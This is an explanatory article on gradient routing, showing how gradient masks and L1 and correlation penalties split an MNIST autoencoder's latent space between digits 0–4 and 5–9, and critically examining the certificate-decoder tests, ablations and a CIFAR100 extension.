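# Splitting an MNIST autoencoder's latent space by digit group with gradient routing

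## How gradient routing works in an autoencoder

Gradient routing is a way to train a neural network in which the designer chooses which parts of the network learn from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried it on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them from those numbers. They used the digits 0–4 to train one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5–9 to train the other half. Afterwards, a decoder given only one half could redraw only the digits that had trained that half.

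The MNIST digits were a deliberately simple first case. The wider aim was to decide in advance where a network stores a given piece of knowledge, so that a designer can delete that knowledge or monitor its use. An autoencoder makes it easy to see why ordinary training doesn't give designers this control.

### The autoencoder and its 32 numbers

The pictures come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has been a standard small test in machine learning since 1998. It contains 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each with a label from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives it as a list of 784 brightness values.

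An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. According to Baldi and Lu (2011), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*, the design dates from the 1980s and began as a way of learning without labels, with the input serving as the correct answer. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the encoding, and the decoder turns the encoding back into an image. The latent space is the space of all possible encodings. In the digit network, the encoder has three layers, which turn the 784 pixel values into 2,048 numbers, then 512, then 32. The decoder uses the same sizes in reverse. The first 16 numbers of the encoding are the top half, and the last 16 are the bottom half.

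Training compares each redrawn image with the original. The reconstruction loss is the mean absolute difference between their pixels. Backpropagation then computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It starts at the loss and works backwards using the chain rule, combining the gradient at a layer's outputs with the effect of the layer's inputs on those outputs to get the gradient at the layer before. An optimiser then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new images.

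Nothing in this loop settles what any one of the 32 numbers stands for. Take two of them, *a* and *b*. An encoder that put out *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead would lose nothing, since a decoder can recover *a* as half the sum of the two and *b* as half their difference. The redrawn images would be identical, and so would the loss. Baldi and Lu put the point in one line for linear autoencoders, where the encoder is just a matrix $B$ and the decoder a matrix $A$. For any invertible matrix $C$,

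$$AB = (AC)(C^{-1}B),$$

so every change of coordinates in the encoding has a matching change in the decoder that cancels it. The digit network is not linear, but the argument carries over. Its encoder ends in a linear layer and its decoder begins by taking weighted sums of the encoding, and those two layers can absorb $C$ and its inverse.

Extra terms in the loss can narrow this freedom but not remove it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that under one common kind of regularisation, a linear autoencoder's encoding is still unique only up to a rotation or reflection. For autoencoders in general, Stowell and Turner (2015), in *Denoising without access to clean data using a partitioned autoencoder*, observed that many equivalent encodings may exist, some easier to interpret than others, and that standard training does not distinguish among them. What the network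 learns about the loop of a 6 may therefore be spread over all 32 numbers, in a way that varies with the random start.

### Masks on the gradient

Gradient routing breaks the symmetry by treating the 32 numbers differently during backpropagation, depending on the image. Its general definition uses the computational graph, which has a node for every value the network computes and an edge from each value to the values computed directly from it (its children). For every training example $x_i$ and every edge $(v,u)$, the designer supplies a weight $\alpha^i_{(v,u)}$. The routed derivative, written with a tilde, is 1 for the loss with respect to itself. For every other node $v$ it is

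$$\frac{\widetilde{\partial} L(x_i)}{\widetilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha^i_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\widetilde{\partial} L(x_i)}{\widetilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u(x_i)}{\partial v}.$$

When every $\alpha$ equals 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, a weight between 0 and 1 shrinks it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The superscript $i$ means that the weights can differ between images, so two images can pass through the same network but send their gradients back along different paths. Routing data to a region means limiting the updates from those data to that region.

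Gradient routing allows a different weight for every edge and every example, but in the digit experiment the weights are all 1 except at the encoder's output, where each image has one of two masks. A mask of sixteen ones followed by sixteen zeros routes the digits 0–4 to the top half, and the reverse mask routes 5–9 to the bottom half. The paper's appendix lists the masks in both orders, and a post announcing the work, also titled *Gradient Routing*, swaps the halves when it reports the result. The order doesn't matter because the two halves are interchangeable before training. Masking adds a few dozen multiplications per image, compared with more than two million in the encoder alone.

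In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, one line is enough:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the output of a layer (the encoding), and `x` is what the next layer receives. The `detach()` operation is a stop-gradient, which returns the same values but makes backpropagation treat them as constants, so no gradient passes through them. The line reduces to `act` where the mask is 1 and to `act.detach()` where it is 0.

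### An example with four numbers

Suppose the encoding had only four numbers, the first two for digits 0–4 and the last two for 5–9. When the network trains on an image of a 3, the mask is [1, 1, 0, 0]. All other values in this example are invented.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mask × output | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
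| (1 − mask) × detached output | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Sum, passed to the decoder | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Gradient arriving from the decoder | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Gradient passed to the encoder | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder receives the encoder's four values unchanged, so the mask doesn't affect the redrawn 3 or its loss. Only the last row differs from ordinary training, because two gradients reach the encoder instead of four.

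Suppose one value in the layer just before the encoding is 2, and it feeds the encoding's four numbers through the weights 0.5, −1, 1 and 0.5. Each weight's gradient is this value times the gradient of the number that weight feeds, which gives 0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, the first weight moves from 0.5 to 0.46, the second moves from −1 to −0.98, and the other two don't change. For an image of an 8, the mask would be [0, 0, 1, 1], so the last two weights would move instead.

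### What the mask leaves alone

The mask does not affect the forward pass, so the trained network does not need it. Training requires knowing whether each image shows a digit from 0–4 or 5–9, but the trained encoder computes all 32 latent values from an unlabelled image.

The two digit groups also share most of the encoder. Excluding the small constant terms, the encoder has about 2.67 million weights, and only the 16,384 in its last layer feed one half of the encoding or the other. The mask divides about 0.6% of the encoder between the digit groups, and the remaining weights are trained on all ten digits. Images of a 3 can also change the blocked numbers indirectly. In the example, the gradient that reaches the earlier value is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.2. Without the mask it would be 0.45, and with other invented numbers the two gradients could differ in sign. Training on this image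 therefore lowers the earlier value, say from 2 to 1.9. Its contribution to the third number also drops from 2 to 1.9, even though the weight between them has not changed.

The decoder still learns from the blocked numbers as if there were no mask. Suppose a gradient of 0.5 arrives at one of the weighted sums in the decoder's first layer. The four weights in that sum get gradients of 0.5 times the encoding: 0.75, −0.25, 0.4 and 1.0. The largest gradient goes to the weight on the fourth number, which the mask blocks. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) described the same problem for language models in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where masking the gradients of a layer's outputs does not block updates to the weights that take those outputs as input. Their later variant of the method computes all gradients normally and then sets the gradients of chosen weights to zero.

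Blocking gradients does not by itself remove information. At the start of training, the third and fourth numbers are random mixtures of the values in the previous layer. A random mixture of informative values is still informative, and it becomes more informative as the shared layers improve. The weights into the blocked half also learn from the digits 5–9, and the right-hand side of an 8 looks much like a 3. The mask only prevents images of 3s from directly training the last-layer weights into that half to redraw 3s. Removing the half's information about 3s requires something else, and Cloud and colleagues used a penalty on the size of the encoding, which applies to all 32 numbers regardless of the mask.

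### Earlier ways to divide a network's representation

Much of the earlier work on interpretable encodings tried to avoid using labels. Researchers in unsupervised disentanglement looked for training methods that would make each number in an encoding follow one factor of variation, such as an object's position or the lighting. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about the models and the data. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so a method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the separated version from the mixed ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, and the random seed and the settings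 seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Gradient routing avoids the problem by using labels. It also has a narrower goal, since it separates only two groups of images and does not give a meaning to each of the 16 numbers within each half.

Other researchers have used labels to choose which parts of a network to use in the forward pass. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) gave each MNIST digit its own group of 16 numbers, called a capsule. During training, they masked out every capsule except the correct digit's before the decoder reconstructed the image. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, such as court opinions and Reddit comments, and replaced each feedforward layer with eight "experts", one for each kind. For each training document, the model uses only the expert that matches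 the document's label.

This separates the parts more strictly than a gradient mask does, because the excluded parts contribute no values for later layers to use. But the network then needs a label, or an estimate of one, when it is in use. Cloud and colleagues also object that each DEMix expert learns from fewer examples, and that one expert learning something does not keep another from learning it too, since the two never process the same text. In the digit network, both halves are present for every image.

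A division can also come from the training objective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, in which the designer writes down a causal model of the task and matches its variables to parts of the network. Training runs the network on two inputs, copies one part's activations from one run into the other, and rewards the output that the causal model predicts for the same swap. If the loss reaches zero, the network provably has the intended causal structure, a guarantee that gradient routing doesn't provide. However, the method requires a causal model, which nobody can write down for many real tasks, and several passes through the network for each example.

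Stowell and Turner had a simpler objective, which was to remove background noise from recordings of birdsong. They had some recordings they knew contained only noise, and on those they penalised any activity in the latent values reserved for birdsong. To clean a recording, they reconstructed it from the birdsong values alone.

The most similar earlier work, which Cloud and colleagues do not cite, is *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015). Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues trained that network on computer-generated faces, which they sorted into batches where only one thing changed, such as the direction of the light. For a lighting batch, they replaced every number in the encoding, except the one reserved for light, with its average over the batch. The decoder could then use only the reserved number to reproduce the differences between the images. On the backward pass, only that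 number received its true gradient. The others received a gradient that pulled them towards their batch average, scaled down to about a hundredth so that it would not outweigh the reconstruction.

That procedure alters the forward pass and requires data in which one factor varies while the others stay fixed. Handwritten digit images aren't grouped that way, but gradient routing needs only a label for each image. However, the weak pull trains the other numbers to stop varying with the light, whereas a gradient mask sets the gradient to zero for the blocked half of a digit's encoding and so doesn't train that half to change.

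## The main experiment and what its test measures

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues combined the masks with two penalties on the encoding to remove information about each half's digits from the other half. They then tested whether this had worked using extra decoders that received only half of the encoding.

### Training and the loss

The encoder and the decoder apply ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero, after each hidden layer. The encoder's last layer has no ReLU, so the 32 numbers can be positive or negative. Training took 200 passes through the 60,000 training images in batches of 2,048, or about 6,000 updates. It used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001. Cloud and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 20 times with different random starts. They did not rotate or otherwise vary the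 images during training, and they write that the clean split depends partly on that choice.

For a batch of $n$ images, write $x_i$ for an image, $\hat z_i$ for its encoding and $\hat x_i$ for the redrawn image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.003\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{784\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\hat x_i\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat z_i\|_1.$$

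The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values in each encoding, averaged over the batch. The third is a correlation penalty, which discourages the two halves of the encoding from varying together. The paper's main text mentions only the L1 penalty, and the correlation penalty appears in the appendix.

The masks block only the gradient of the reconstruction loss. When the network trains on a 3, the L1 penalty therefore pushes each number in the bottom half towards zero, with no opposing push from the reconstruction loss. The L1 push stays constant as the number shrinks, because the slope of $|z|$ is the same at 0.01 as at 10. The top half gets the same push, but there the reconstruction loss counteracts it wherever a number helps to reconstruct the 3.

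Raising the absolute value of one number in the encoding by 1 adds 0.003 to an image's loss, as much as an extra 0.003 × 784 ≈ 2.35 of pixel error summed over the whole image. For an image of a 3, making that change to a number in the top half lowers the loss if it reduces the summed pixel error by more than 2.35. Changing a number in the bottom half might reduce the error just as much, but the mask keeps that reduction from influencing the encoder directly.

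The encoder can't set the bottom half to zero for every image, because those numbers are used to represent the digits 5–9. They have to be informative for an 8 and nearly zero for a 3, although the two digits share most of their curves. In the discussion under their announcement post, Cloud and colleagues said the split needs a strong penalty because of this resemblance, since training favours features that many kinds of image share.

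### A discrepancy in the correlation penalty

The appendix describes the third term as a sum of absolute correlations between the numbers in the top half and those in the bottom half. The formula printed there is different. Take one number from each half, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be their distances from their batch averages on image $i$. The absolute correlation is the expression on the left below, and the appendix prints the one on the right:

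$$\frac{\left|\sum_i a_i b_i\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sum_i |a_i|\,|b_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Positive and negative products can cancel in the expression on the left, but not in the one on the right. Suppose a batch has four images, the first two of digits 0–4 and the last two of digits 5–9. If $a$ is 1, −1, 1, −1 and $b$ is 1, 1, −1, −1, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1. These sum to zero, so the correlation is zero, but the printed formula gives 1, its highest possible value. If instead $a$ is 1, −1, 0, 0 and $b$ is 0, 0, 1, −1, both expressions are zero.

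In the second case, each number is active for only one digit group, which is the pattern the experiment was meant to produce. As printed, the penalty directly favors that pattern. A true correlation penalty would be just as low for two numbers that varied independently, even if both carried information about all ten digits. The formula may be a misprint, but the main result doesn't depend on it, since the split also appeared in runs without this penalty.

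### The certificates

To test the split, Cloud and colleagues trained what they call a certificate, a separate decoder that receives only one half of the encoding. The encoder turns each image into 32 numbers, and the certificate for the bottom half tries to redraw the image from the last 16. Its reconstruction loss updates its own weights but not the encoder's, so training the certificate can't cause the encoder to put anything extra into the bottom half. The certificate is a three-layer network like the main decoder, and it trains on all ten digits, so it has the chance to learn to redraw a 3 if the bottom half contains the information needed.

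If the main decoder can redraw a digit and the certificate can't, Cloud and colleagues conclude that the features for that digit are in the top half and not in the bottom half. The rest of this section is about the second claim. The first doesn't quite follow from one certificate, because information can also lie in the combination of the two halves. Suppose a number in the top half equals *m* + *r* and a number in the bottom half equals *r*, where *m* describes the shape of a 3 and *r* varies from image to image independently of *m*. The main decoder can recover *m* by subtraction. A certificate that receives only *r* can't recover anything about the shape, but a decoder that receives only the top half would also get just a blurred version of it, because *r* obscures *m*.

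A certificate for the top half can rule this out. Cloud and colleagues included only the bottom-half certificate in the first version of their paper, posted on 6 October 2024, and added the top-half certificate in the revision of 29 November.

### The result

Over the 20 runs, the bottom-half certificate's average reconstruction loss on held-out validation images was 0.32 for the digits 0–4 and 0.08 for the digits 5–9. The 5th and 95th percentiles across runs were 0.31 and 0.33 for 0–4, and 0.08 and 0.09 for 5–9. The fourfold gap is therefore much too large to be explained by the random start or the order of the images.

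The redrawn images show the same contrast. The certificate's versions of 5–9 resemble the originals, but for the digits 0–4 it draws nearly the same image every time, whichever digit the original was. The top-half certificate does the reverse, redrawing 0–4 accurately but keeping almost nothing specific to each 5–9. The paper presents the top-half results as pictures, without losses. It describes the main decoder's loss on all ten digits as low, but gives no number in the text.

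We would expect a decoder with almost no information about the digit to produce a nearly constant image. When the loss is the mean absolute error, the best single guess for a pixel is its median over the images. Raising the guess slightly reduces the error on every image where the pixel is brighter and increases it on every image where the pixel is darker, so the two effects balance when half the images lie on each side. If a certificate's input revealed only that a digit came from 0–4, the certificate would minimize its loss by outputting the pixelwise median of those digits.

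Cloud and colleagues do not report the loss that a constant image would give. Without that baseline, the loss of 0.32 shows that the certificate does much worse on 0–4 than on 5–9, but not how close it comes to complete failure.

### Does a failed decoder mean the information is gone?

Cloud and colleagues draw different conclusions from these results in the paper and the post. In the paper, they write that the near-constant images suggest they have "successfully eliminated most information relevant to digits 0-4", and a caption refers to "the absence of information" in the bottom half. In the post, they conclude only that the information is "not easily extractible" from that half. The post's wording fits the test better because, although a successful certificate proves that the information is present, a failure shows only that this network, trained in this way, did not extract it.

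The failure is still good evidence because the experiment includes two useful controls. First, the same certificate redraws 5–9 well from the same 16 numbers, so it is not simply too small or too briefly trained to redraw digits. Second, Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder, without masks or penalties, on only one group of digits, and its encoding still allowed low-error reconstruction of the other group. Decoders of this kind can evidently use information about digits that the encoder never saw, if the encoding contains it in an ordinary form.

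The bottom half probably retains some information about the digits 0–4, regardless of what the certificate outputs. If its 16 numbers are close to zero for a 3 and far from zero for an 8, their size alone is enough to tell which group the digit belongs to. The post calls the split "a non-linear kind of concept erasure", and concept erasure normally means making a given property unreadable from a representation. Here the split erases what distinguishes one image of 0–4 from another, while membership in that group stays easy to read.

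A stronger decoder might recover more. It could have wider layers, train for longer, or train only on the digits 0–4, so that none of its capacity went to the easier digits. The existing certificate is a fair match for the main decoder, but there is no reason to think it extracts all the information in the 16 numbers.

A more specific worry is that very small values could still carry information, because the L1 penalty acts on the size of the numbers and not on how much information they carry. Suppose two of the numbers in the bottom half are 0.002 and −0.001 for one image of a 3, and 0.001 and 0.003 for another (invented values). Multiplied by 1,000, they would distinguish the two images as well as any other numbers in the encoding. Shrinking them would lose almost no information, since a standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits even at these sizes. The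 encoder is also unlikely to produce exact zeros, because its last layer has no ReLU to set negative values to zero.

The certificate would have trouble using such small values. Its weights on the 16 inputs start between −0.25 and 0.25 under PyTorch's default settings. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per update, so even 6,000 updates in the same direction would add only about 6. Later layers could amplify the signal, but the same network must also handle the full-sized values for 5–9. A better test would rescale the bottom half for the digits 0–4 until its numbers varied as much as those in a normal encoding, and then train a new decoder on the result. If that decoder worked, a designer could still fix the problem by adding a little random noise to the encoding, which would obscure the small values and barely affect the large ones.

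A third possible test is a classifier that predicts the digit from the wrong half. This is easier than redrawing the image, which also requires the slant, thickness and position of the strokes. The certificate's constant images do not show that such a classifier would fail. A certificate that could reliably tell a 1 from a 0 could at least draw a typical 1 or a typical 0, but the mean absolute error can hide weaker information. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so if a pixel is white in 30% of the images of 0–4, the best guess is black. If faint traces in the encoding raise the chance to 45% for some images, the best guess is still black, and the certificate's output does not change. With a squared error, the best guess would be the average, which would move from 30% to 45% of full brightness.

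A classifier outputs a probability for each digit, so even faint traces could change its output. Accuracy clearly above chance (about one in five) on the digits 0–4 would show that the bottom half still contains information that distinguishes them. The check would also take little compute. In *Creating Interpretable Latent Spaces with Gradient Routing*, a later post about a different digit autoencoder, picking the largest number in the encoding identified the digit 92.58% of the time. But those numbers were meant to represent the digits, so the result isn't evidence about a wrong half. For the split autoencoder, Cloud and colleagues don't report a classifier on the wrong half, a stronger decoder, or a test with rescaled values.

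## Ablation experiments: what causes the split

The main experiment used gradient masks and two penalties together, so its result alone doesn't show which of them caused the split. Cloud and colleagues therefore ran ablation experiments, repeating the training with one or more ingredients removed or changed. They compared ten versions, including the original, training each 20 times.

### The ten settings

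The table shows the bottom-half certificate's average reconstruction loss, with approximate 95% confidence intervals. A high loss on digits 0–4 and a low loss on digits 5–9 indicate a split. The penalty weights are the same as in the main experiment except where marked.

| Gradient masks | Penalties | Other changes | Loss on 0–4 | Loss on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | None (ordinary autoencoder) | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.00 |
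| No | Both | None | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| Yes | None | Separate decoders | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Yes | None | None | 0.32 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Yes | Both | None (main experiment) | 0.32 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Yes | Both | Separate decoders | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.00 |
| Yes | L1 only | None | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| For 5–9 only | Both, with L1 raised to 0.02 on the bottom half | None | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
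| No | None | Trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| No | L1 only, at 0.001 | Trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.00 |

The versions with separate decoders replace the single main decoder with two, one that learns to reconstruct digits 0–4 and one that learns to reconstruct 5–9. The certificate works as before.

By a rough calculation, a completely black image would have a loss of about 0.26 on either digit group. The paper's appendix gives 0.5 as both the mean and the standard deviation for normalising the images. If this is the usual PyTorch setting, black becomes −1 and white becomes 1. The average MNIST pixel has about 13% of full brightness, so the loss would be about 2 × 0.13 = 0.26. A certificate with a loss of 0.27 or more would then have done no better than a black image, and the difference between 0.28 and 0.32 would be a poor guide to how much information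 about 0–4 remained in the bottom half.

### Masks and penalties together

In the ordinary autoencoder, the certificate reconstructs all ten digits well from the bottom half of the encoding. Sixteen numbers per image are therefore enough to represent any of the digits, so limited capacity does not explain the failures elsewhere in the table.

The penalties alone raise the loss to 0.13 on both groups. Neither penalty uses the labels, so neither can favour one group in a particular half. The masks alone, with separate decoders, give losses of 0.09 and 0.08, practically the same as ordinary training. This fits the earlier point that blocking a gradient doesn't remove information.

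In the main experiment, the penalties still apply to the digits 5–9, but the certificate reconstructs them as well as it does in the ordinary autoencoder. This is because the masks force the encoder to put most of its information about an 8, for example, in the bottom half, which is the half that the certificate receives. Without masks, the encoder can spread that information over both halves, so the certificate receives only part of it.

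The loss formula suggests that the L1 penalty and the masks work together through the one-sided push described earlier. For a 3, the penalty shrinks the numbers in the bottom half, and the reconstruction loss doesn't counteract it. Nothing would shrink those numbers without the penalty, and if the masks were removed, the reconstruction loss would counteract the shrinking in both halves. On this account, the number of decoders shouldn't matter much, and it doesn't with both penalties, where separate decoders give 0.33 and 0.07. This is still an inference, because Cloud and colleagues don't report how large the numbers in each half are for each digit group, though that would be easy to measure.

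Dropping the correlation penalty changes the losses to 0.28 and 0.11. Cloud and colleagues conclude that this penalty helps but isn't necessary, which seems right. The harm is clearer on 5–9, perhaps because the top half then holds some of the information the main decoder uses to reconstruct those digits. They did not test masks and the correlation penalty without the L1 penalty, so the table shows that L1 is enough when combined with masks, but not that it is the only penalty that would work.

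### Masks without penalties and with one decoder

One result doesn't fit this account. With masks, no penalties and the usual single decoder, the certificate fails on both groups, with a loss of 0.32 on each. The same training with separate decoders leaves both groups readable. Cloud and colleagues cite both versions as evidence that splitting requires regularisation, but don't discuss why the two fail in opposite ways.

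The penalties' apparent effect depends on the number of decoders. With separate decoders, adding the penalties raises the loss on 0–4 from 0.09 to 0.33 and barely changes the loss on 5–9, so they seem to remove information about 0–4. With a single decoder, the loss on 0–4 is 0.32 with or without the penalties, but adding them lowers the loss on 5–9 from 0.32 to 0.08, so they seem to restore information about the digits that the bottom half was meant to represent.

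The narrow confidence intervals suggest that this failure is consistent across runs. One possible cause is a conflict between the halves. When a single decoder reconstructs a 3, it also receives the bottom half, through weights it uses for 8s. If the bottom half adds unwanted strokes, training on 3s can correct them only by changing the top half, because the mask blocks gradients from 3s to the bottom half. The same problem occurs in reverse for 8s.

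A toy case shows how the values in the two halves could keep growing in opposite directions. Suppose each half contains one number, *t* in the top half and *b* in the bottom half. Both are the same for every image and start at 0, and the decoder adds them. The target output is 1 for 3s and −1 for 8s. Each update on a 3 can change only *t* and raises it by 0.1, while each update on an 8 can change only *b* and lowers it by 0.1. After 1,000 updates on each group, *t* is 100, *b* is −100 and the output is still 0.

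In ordinary training, both groups would update both numbers, and their updates would cancel. A penalty that pulled each number back by 0.1 per update would also stop the growth. Separate decoders would stop it too, since each could reach its target by adding its own constant. The real encoder can learn to tell a 3 from an 8, which should end the conflict, but by then the values may have grown too large for training to recover. The certificate would then fail on every digit because the encoding had become useless.

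Another possibility is that the main decoder still works but needs both halves together. The bottom half might contain mostly corrections to the top half's contribution, which would be of little use to the certificate because it doesn't receive the top half. The main decoder's loss would help separate the two explanations. If it were also about 0.32, the training had broken down. However, the ablation table lists only the certificate's losses.

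### Training on 5–9 alone

Training the encoder without 0–4 is a simpler method, but it isn't enough to keep those digits out of an encoding without a penalty. In the control run by Cloud and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the certificate still trained on all ten digits and redrew 0–4 with a loss of 0.08, the same as for 5–9.

Other researchers have seen autoencoders generalise in this way. In *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network using Negative Learning*, Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017) trained an autoencoder on MNIST without the 3s and 5s. It still reconstructed both digits fairly accurately, and even random shapes. Their decoder wasn't trained on the missing digits either, which makes the result more surprising than the one in the table. But their encoding had 500 numbers, so it had to discard very little.

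The generalisation also depends on which digits are missing. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that the reconstruction loss penalises errors on the training images but doesn't limit what else the network can redraw. In their example, an autoencoder trained on 4, 5 and 7 can redraw an unseen 1 with a small error, but an unseen 8 produces a large one. An average over the digits 0–4 could hide such differences.

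Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, trained an autoencoder on the same three digits with an encoding of only two numbers. They searched the latent space and found an image that resembled none of the three digits, yet the network reconstructed it with a lower loss than any real training image. They could find such images only for some random starts and choices of digits, and sometimes a region that produced them vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. The loss of 0.08 on unseen digits is therefore a solid finding about this autoencoder, but it may not hold for every small network.

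Adding an L1 penalty when training only on 5–9 raises the loss on 0–4 to 0.27, about the level of a blank image, while the loss on 5–9 is 0.11. Cloud and colleagues call this penalty high, although its listed weight of 0.001 is a third of the weight in the main experiment. They acknowledge in the appendix that filtered data and an L1 penalty can produce split encodings without gradient routing.

They also wrote that filtering the training data alone cannot produce a specialised encoding, citing the version without a penalty. This is correct as worded, but it is a weak argument for masks over filtering, because the masks with separate decoders didn't produce a split without a penalty either. With an L1 penalty, filtering gives 0.27 and 0.11, almost the same as the 0.28 and 0.11 for masks without the correlation penalty. The comparison is not exact, since the penalties have different weights.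 The certificate is also given only half of the encoding, while the filtered network uses all of it for 5–9, and a decoder given all 32 numbers might recover more of 0–4.

Gradient routing has the advantage of training a single network for all ten digits. An autoencoder trained only on 5–9 has no part meant for 0–4, so a designer would need a second autoencoder for those digits and a way to choose between the two for an unlabelled image.

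The filtered version also shows that the L1 penalty can hide 0–4 in a second way. That network never trains on a 3, so the penalty can't have directly trained it to shrink its response to 3s. More likely, the penalty makes the encoder drop any feature that reduces the error on 5–9 by less than it adds to the penalty, including some features that a decoder needs for 0–4. This probably also happens in the bottom half of the routed network, where the penalty directly shrinks the response to 0–4 as well. Applying the L1 penalty only to images of 5–9 while keeping the masks would show how much this second effect contributes.

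### A harder variant

Cloud and colleagues also let the digits 0–4 update both halves, while 5–9 could still update only the bottom half. This makes the split harder to achieve because images of 3s, for example, now directly train the bottom half to help redraw 3s, which the split is supposed to prevent. To compensate, they raised the L1 penalty on the bottom half from 0.003 to 0.02. The certificate's loss was 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9, a clear gap but a smaller one than in the main experiment.

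The heavier penalty probably causes much of the split. Raising the absolute value of a number in the bottom half by 1 now lowers the total loss only if it reduces the summed pixel error by more than about 15.7, compared with 2.35 in the top half. The encoder can use either half for a 3, so the difference in penalties strongly favors the top half.

But the penalty can't explain the whole result. Without any masks, it would push 5–9 into the top half too, and the certificate should do badly on both groups. The remaining mask prevents this by blocking the reconstruction gradient from 5–9 to the top half. So in this variant, the penalty seems to keep 0–4 out of the bottom half, and the mask seems to keep 5–9 in it. Two versions would test this, one with the heavier penalty and no masks, and one with the remaining mask and the default penalty, but Cloud and colleagues report neither.

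### An "unnatural" target

Cloud and colleagues think the split needs such heavy regularisation because it is "unnatural" to separate digits that share strokes. Munawar and colleagues similarly note that a 3 can pass for part of an 8, and a 5 for part of a 6. Splitting 0–4 from 5–9 separates several lookalikes, including 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 1 and 7.

An autoencoder can fail to redraw some digits while still redrawing others that share strokes with them. Munawar and colleagues went on to alternate ordinary training with steps that increased the loss on 3s and 5s. Their autoencoder then redrew those digits as the nearest shapes that training allowed, but could still redraw 8s and 6s. However, they tested the autoencoder as a whole and didn't train a new decoder on its encoding, so the encoding may still have contained enough information to redraw a 3.

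If resemblance is the main obstacle, a division that keeps lookalike digits together should be easier to learn. Cloud and colleagues tried other divisions without changing the settings, and most gave similar losses but less striking pictures. They also split the encoding into ten parts, one per digit. They don't publish these results or list the divisions, so readers can't check whether those that keep lookalikes together did better. The division at 5 may have given the best pictures because they had chosen the settings for it.

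The paper acknowledges that the split is sensitive to the choice of settings. Over a wide range of settings, the bottom-half certificate had a higher average loss on 0–4 than on 5–9, which the paper counts as a quantitative split. This test is lenient, since even a small gap would pass. Outside the settings chosen for the main experiment, the reconstructed images of the two groups differed less visibly in quality.

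## Tests on other image models and language models

Apart from the unpublished digit divisions, Cloud and colleagues tested the split on one other kind of image, photographs. Most later work on gradient routing uses language models and aims to make knowledge removable rather than an encoding readable.

### A classifier for photographs

Cloud and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained it so that one half of its encoding would represent classes 0–49 and the other half classes 50–99. The standard class numbers follow alphabetical order, so this split is as arbitrary as the one between digits 4 and 5, and it separates maple trees from oak trees and leopards from tigers.

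In four runs, the masks split the encoding in this network too, but the classifier became markedly less accurate. The paper charts the accuracies but gives no values in the text. It attributes the split to gradient routing and says the L1 penalty only helped. On MNIST, by contrast, masks with separate decoders left both digit groups readable until the penalties were added.

In the discussion under the announcement post, however, one of the paper's authors wrote that the photographs, like the digits, need strong regularisation because their classes share features such as edge detectors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the penalty does matter less for the classifier, one reason may be that a classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it identify the class. An autoencoder has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image, and that detail is more likely to be useful for other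 classes.

In the same reply, Cloud and colleagues predicted that larger image models would need at least as much regularisation if the classes were divided evenly. Routing only a few classes and training on the rest as usual might work better, but they hadn't tried it. The later language-model experiments use this kind of uneven division.

### One number per digit

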